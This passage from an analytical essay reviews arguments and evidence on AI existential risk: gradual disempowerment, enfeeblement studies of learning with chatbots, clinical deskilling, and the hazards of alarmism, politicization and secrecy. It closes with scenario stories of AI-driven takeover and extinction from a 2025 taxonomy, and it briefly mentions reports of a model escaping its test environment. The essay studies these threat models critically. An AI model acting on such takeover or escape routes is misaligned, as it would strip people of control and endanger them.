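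Wiblin raised the objection that if humans own the AI systems, the profits flow back to humans, who should become richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud compared these owners to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep collecting some small rent forever. The comparison supports a loss of influence much better than extinction, since the aristocrats lost their dominance but survived.

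Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period first, in which goods and services become cheap. The danger comes when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. This partly answers Christiano's calculation, because someone 5,000 times richer could buy less land than before if it cost 10,000 times as much. But they could still buy half as much, and anyone who already owned a farm would not need to buy one. People would starve only if they also lost their property rights or most of their income, so the argument still depends on the political part.

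Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, a broader outcome than extinction. He also said that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. In that future, displacement is a Tier 2 condition in the original sense, because it leaves people less able to prevent another disaster.

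*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is questionable because mass displacement would disrupt the same societies that build the chips and pay for the research. Duvenaud's version requires protests strong enough to frighten governments into repression but too weak to make them slow automation. He thinks competition between states would keep governments from slowing it, so his argument depends on the same failure of coordination as a race between developers.

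A second 2026 paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, counts disempowerment as existential only if people lose their influence over the decisions that matter and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Automation alone does not meet this test. If machines did all the work in a country but its citizens could still change the rules the machines operated under, the citizens would not be disempowered in this sense. Even permanent disempowerment would not meet the ARCHES threshold as long as people survived.

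### What labor statistics can show

The first step of the argument is the easiest to measure. If companies were replacing people with AI, the number of jobs in the affected occupations might fall below its earlier trend. Layoff figures could miss this, because a company can also shrink its workforce by not hiring.

Such a gap would be hard to interpret. Its size would depend on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and employers could have cut back on hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. If the rest of the economy was adding jobs, it would still need many human workers.

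A better measure of leverage might be the share of national income that goes to workers, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60% in the United States. A large and lasting fall would mean that people were earning less of the country's income by doing work that others need. Step 4 also depends on who receives the income that no longer goes to workers, which this measure doesn't capture. If most people owned shares or received generous public payments, they could keep much of their power even after losing their wages.

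Employment figures could also miss an early loss of human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with autonomous AI agents. If those teams outcompete people working alone, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though a human still holds the job.

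None of these measures bears on step 3, in which companies can do without humans altogether. Evidence for that would have to come from the companies' supply chains and customers. Critch and Russell give one real example of harmful interactions between automated firms, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from several companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash shows that automated trade can cause harm without anyone intending it, but people were still using the algorithms and could turn them off.

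## Enfeeblement and impaired discussion of the risk

To avoid deploying a dangerous AI, people have to recognize the danger and agree on what to do about it. The last two social conditions in ARCHES would make both harder. Enfeeblement weakens the judgement of individuals and institutions. Impaired discussion keeps them from pooling what they know and acting on it, even if their judgement is intact.

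### From reliance to mismanaged technology

Critch and Krueger use "enfeeblement" for any physical or mental weakening of humans that results from AI assistance or interference. In their example, machines take over most or all human labor, and people gradually grow physically and mentally weaker. Individuals and institutions then make worse decisions, until they mismanage the hazardous technologies that earlier generations left them. Those could include AI systems, but enfeeblement would also raise the risk from other technologies, such as nuclear weapons.

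Suppose a laboratory's engineers have relied on AI for so long that none of them can evaluate a new system on their own. They ask an AI to do it. The AI overlooks a dangerous ability, and nobody there knows enough to notice. If the new system is powerful enough, this is a case of unrecognized prepotence.

People have long given up skills to machines. Most adults who own a calculator are slow at long division, for example. Losing a skill does little harm if the tool that replaced it is reliable and stays available. For extinction risk, the skills that matter most are those people need to check an AI, because they cannot safely rely on an untrustworthy system's assessment of its own safety. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but someone would still have to judge whether to trust those systems.

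AI can also improve decisions. ARCHES includes AI-assisted deliberation among its research directions, and a regulator with a good AI adviser may well decide better than a predecessor who worked alone. The case that enfeeblement is a hazard therefore needs evidence that people do worse while they still have AI, at least when it is wrong, as well as evidence that they do worse once they lose it.

### Experiments on learning with AI

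In 2020, Critch and Krueger acknowledged that much of the research on how the internet and other media affect health was observational. Researchers had compared people who already behaved differently, so it was hard to tell what caused what. Several teams have since run randomized experiments in which they gave some people AI help, took it away, and compared them with people who never had it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how AI chatbots affected math learning among nearly a thousand students. The students came from about fifty classrooms in one large Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Its practice grades were 48% higher than those of students without AI, but when everyone then worked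 alone, its grades were 17% lower than theirs. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Its practice grades were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and it largely avoided the later loss.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after a session of only 10 to 15 minutes. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that could supply any answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped more of them.

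Part of that gap was probably an artefact of how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test without help before starting, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, it was 76% against 89%.

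These participants may not have lost any skill. People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, and participants were paid the same whether or not their answers were right. Some may have been annoyed at losing the help. Liu and colleagues think that AI makes people less persistent, but the increase in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment. They also tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. They present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but such a short session is weak evidence for it.

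Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, mostly GPT-4o. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, that group averaged 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56.3%. A week later it was 3.9 points ahead, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

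Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain by nearly half. Nobody broke the rules a week later. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, so the harmful results aren't typical. However, many experiments in this field use AI systems adapted for teaching, which should do less damage than an ordinary chatbot.

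How people use the AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants who had asked for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Similarly, in Contractor and Reyes's study, the few students who had AI write their essays had no advantage left a week later. Participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted answers may have been less motivated from the start. But Bastani and colleagues assigned hints at random, and hints still worked much better.

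Contractor and Reyes also held study time fixed, whereas most students can stop when their homework is done. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform, concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on math problems and how much they learned from them. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 students in a course on mathematical proof. Students with early access to AI help got slightly better homework scores, but there was no significant difference on the exam.

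All the chatbots in these experiments are outdated, especially GPT-4. Better chatbots make fewer mistakes, so relying on them is both safer and more tempting.

### Skills for checking the machine

The experiment most relevant to overseeing AI is also one of the smallest. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that would write all the code on request. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which required programmers to spot and explain errors. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

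Anthropic sells AI models that write code, so it had little commercial reason to want this result. However, these programmers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. The skill could still disappear over a generation as experts retire, which fits the ARCHES account of people who inherit technology they cannot manage.

A study of doctors provides some evidence on whether using AI erodes skills that people already have. AI software can point out suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without this software, in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, and the medical review *Augmentation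 or erosion?* points out that a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. Their study wasn't randomized either, but it was larger, with 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors who worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies at the start and 27.2% at the end. This result makes a large loss look less likely to be the rule, but given the statistical uncertainty, it can't rule out a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

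*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the recent experiments with chatbots do not by themselves show a lasting loss of skill. Even a lasting loss at one task would not be a general decline. A doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps can still read a contract or tell when a colleague is bluffing, and may have used the time saved to get better at something else. The ARCHES argument holds only if people lose judgement across many tasks, or at least in the few jobs where someone decides whether to deploy a dangerous system.

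### Watching for a decline

As a remedy for enfeeblement, Critch and Krueger propose continually measuring people's attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. With measures that everyone can agree on, society would notice a widespread decline when it began.

Something like this already exists for literacy and numeracy. PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Students in most industrialized countries read worse in 2025 than in 2022 (Sawchuk, *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, 2026). Math scores also fell sharply across the OECD.

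Chatbots also spread through schools during those three years. But the OECD's announcement mentions social and economic factors and digital distraction as well as AI. Downes, in *PISA 2025* (2026), was surprised that the announcement left out Covid, and expected all the popular explanations to be partly true and partly false. People noticed the decline, so PISA does the job that Critch and Krueger wanted, but its results don't show what to do about it. Finding that out would take randomized experiments lasting years, and the AI being studied would be obsolete by the time the results came in.

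### Four ways to spoil a discussion

People with excellent judgement can still fail to deal with a danger if they cannot discuss it properly. Critch and Krueger describe four ways this could happen with existential safety: alarmism, politicization, secrecy about dangerous information, and association with science fiction. They offer no technical research on these problems, though they think social science might help.

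Alarmism, or repeatedly raising fears that turn out to be unreasonable, makes others stop listening, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Extinction warnings are especially vulnerable to this, because a warning that leads to effective precautions looks like a false alarm afterwards.

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments, in which 10,800 people saw different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against the complaint, at least for the effect of a few headlines. It is poor evidence on whether people stop believing warnings that prove false, because that would take years of failed warnings.

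Politicization happens when people's views on the danger become tied to their political ideology. Critch and Krueger's example is climate change, where beliefs in 2020 were strongly correlated with political party. Politicization can also harm experts' work. ARCHES cites research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, and that political pressure can affect which problems scientists choose to study.

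AI can become an election issue without becoming politicized in this sense. Voters may care about it because of their jobs, and candidates from rival parties may promise much the same thing. High public concern doesn't rule out politicization, since the concern could come mostly from one side. A better test would be whether a person's party predicts their view of the extinction risk, and whether the gap between parties is growing.

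Secrecy is harder to condemn, because some information is dangerous. An account of how a model escaped from its test environment could help other laboratories prevent an escape, but it could also help somebody cause one. Yet researchers cannot work together on problems they keep secret from each other. Companies also have commercial secrets and reputations to protect. When a company dismisses a safety researcher over confidential information, outsiders can rarely tell whether it was protecting that information or punishing the researcher for criticism. In either case, the researcher's colleagues may become more cautious.

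Critch and Krueger suggest checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views to each other and in public. The pacing letter is encouraging, but it was an easy test, because the employees who signed had the support of a chief executive and did not have to reveal anything confidential. An employee who thinks a particular product is unsafe has much less support.

Critch and Krueger also suggest checking whether the public and the experts agree about the risks. This is difficult when the experts disagree, as the two of them do about where most of the danger lies.

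As for science fiction, Critch and Krueger thought that sensational media reports had put some academics off the subject of existential risk from AI. That has become less of a problem. Hundreds of scientists, developers and public figures have since warned that AI could cause human extinction. The signatories of a 2023 statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited AI researchers in history according to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025).

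People could cause all four problems in their own discussion without AI. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worry more about how AI could damage discussion. Their eight speculative hazards include "eroded epistemics", in which personalized disinformation and very persuasive AI systems make people less rational. This could damage discussion of any subject, including AI.

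The same list includes enfeeblement. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe organizations handing control to AI to keep up with a faster world, until people have little reason to learn anything. Because they count a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, enfeeblement could qualify even if everyone survived. Their paper parallels ARCHES on this point, but it does not cite ARCHES and shares no author with it.

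### "But how?"

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy to answer the many people who respond to extinction warnings by asking how AI would kill everyone. They classify "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, another institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. The paper includes a story for each category. It builds on Critch's earlier work with Russell but does not cite ARCHES.

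The story in which nobody intends to kill resembles the production web, but it also gives at least one answer to how people without work would lose the influence of their votes, which ARCHES had left open. Robots become popular companions, win legal rights and eventually outnumber human voters. People then lose their political power along with their jobs, and cannot stop solar panels from replacing farmland.

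In another story, robotics companies become powerful enough to threaten governments. To many people's surprise, supporting the companies becomes a left-wing or right-wing cause, and most legislatures cannot agree on how to regulate them. Fighting breaks out, and a desperate company releases a lethal pathogen. ARCHES never explained how politicization might lead to extinction. In this story politicization clearly contributes to it, although ARCHES excludes new weapons of this kind from its scope.

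Critch and Tsimerman think people may hesitate to raise such scenarios, even if everyone privately finds them plausible, because nobody wants to sound fantastical. Publishing the stories makes them easier to mention. The paper proposes no solutions, because solutions would raise political questions about who should have the power to prevent a catastrophe. Leaving them out may help keep the subject out of party politics, but it gives a reader who accepts the danger no specific proposal to support.

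The stories are a fair answer to someone who cannot imagine any route to extinction, but they do less to explain why extinction is likely, because each detail that makes a story more vivid also makes it less probable. Some details come with dates. In the stories, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and take over almost all remaining work in 2030. Critch and Tsimerman present these events as possibilities, but if people still have jobs in 2030, critics will be able to cite the stories as a false alarm. A survey experiment like the one by Hoes and Gilardi could test whether the stories persuade sceptics or just remind them of films.
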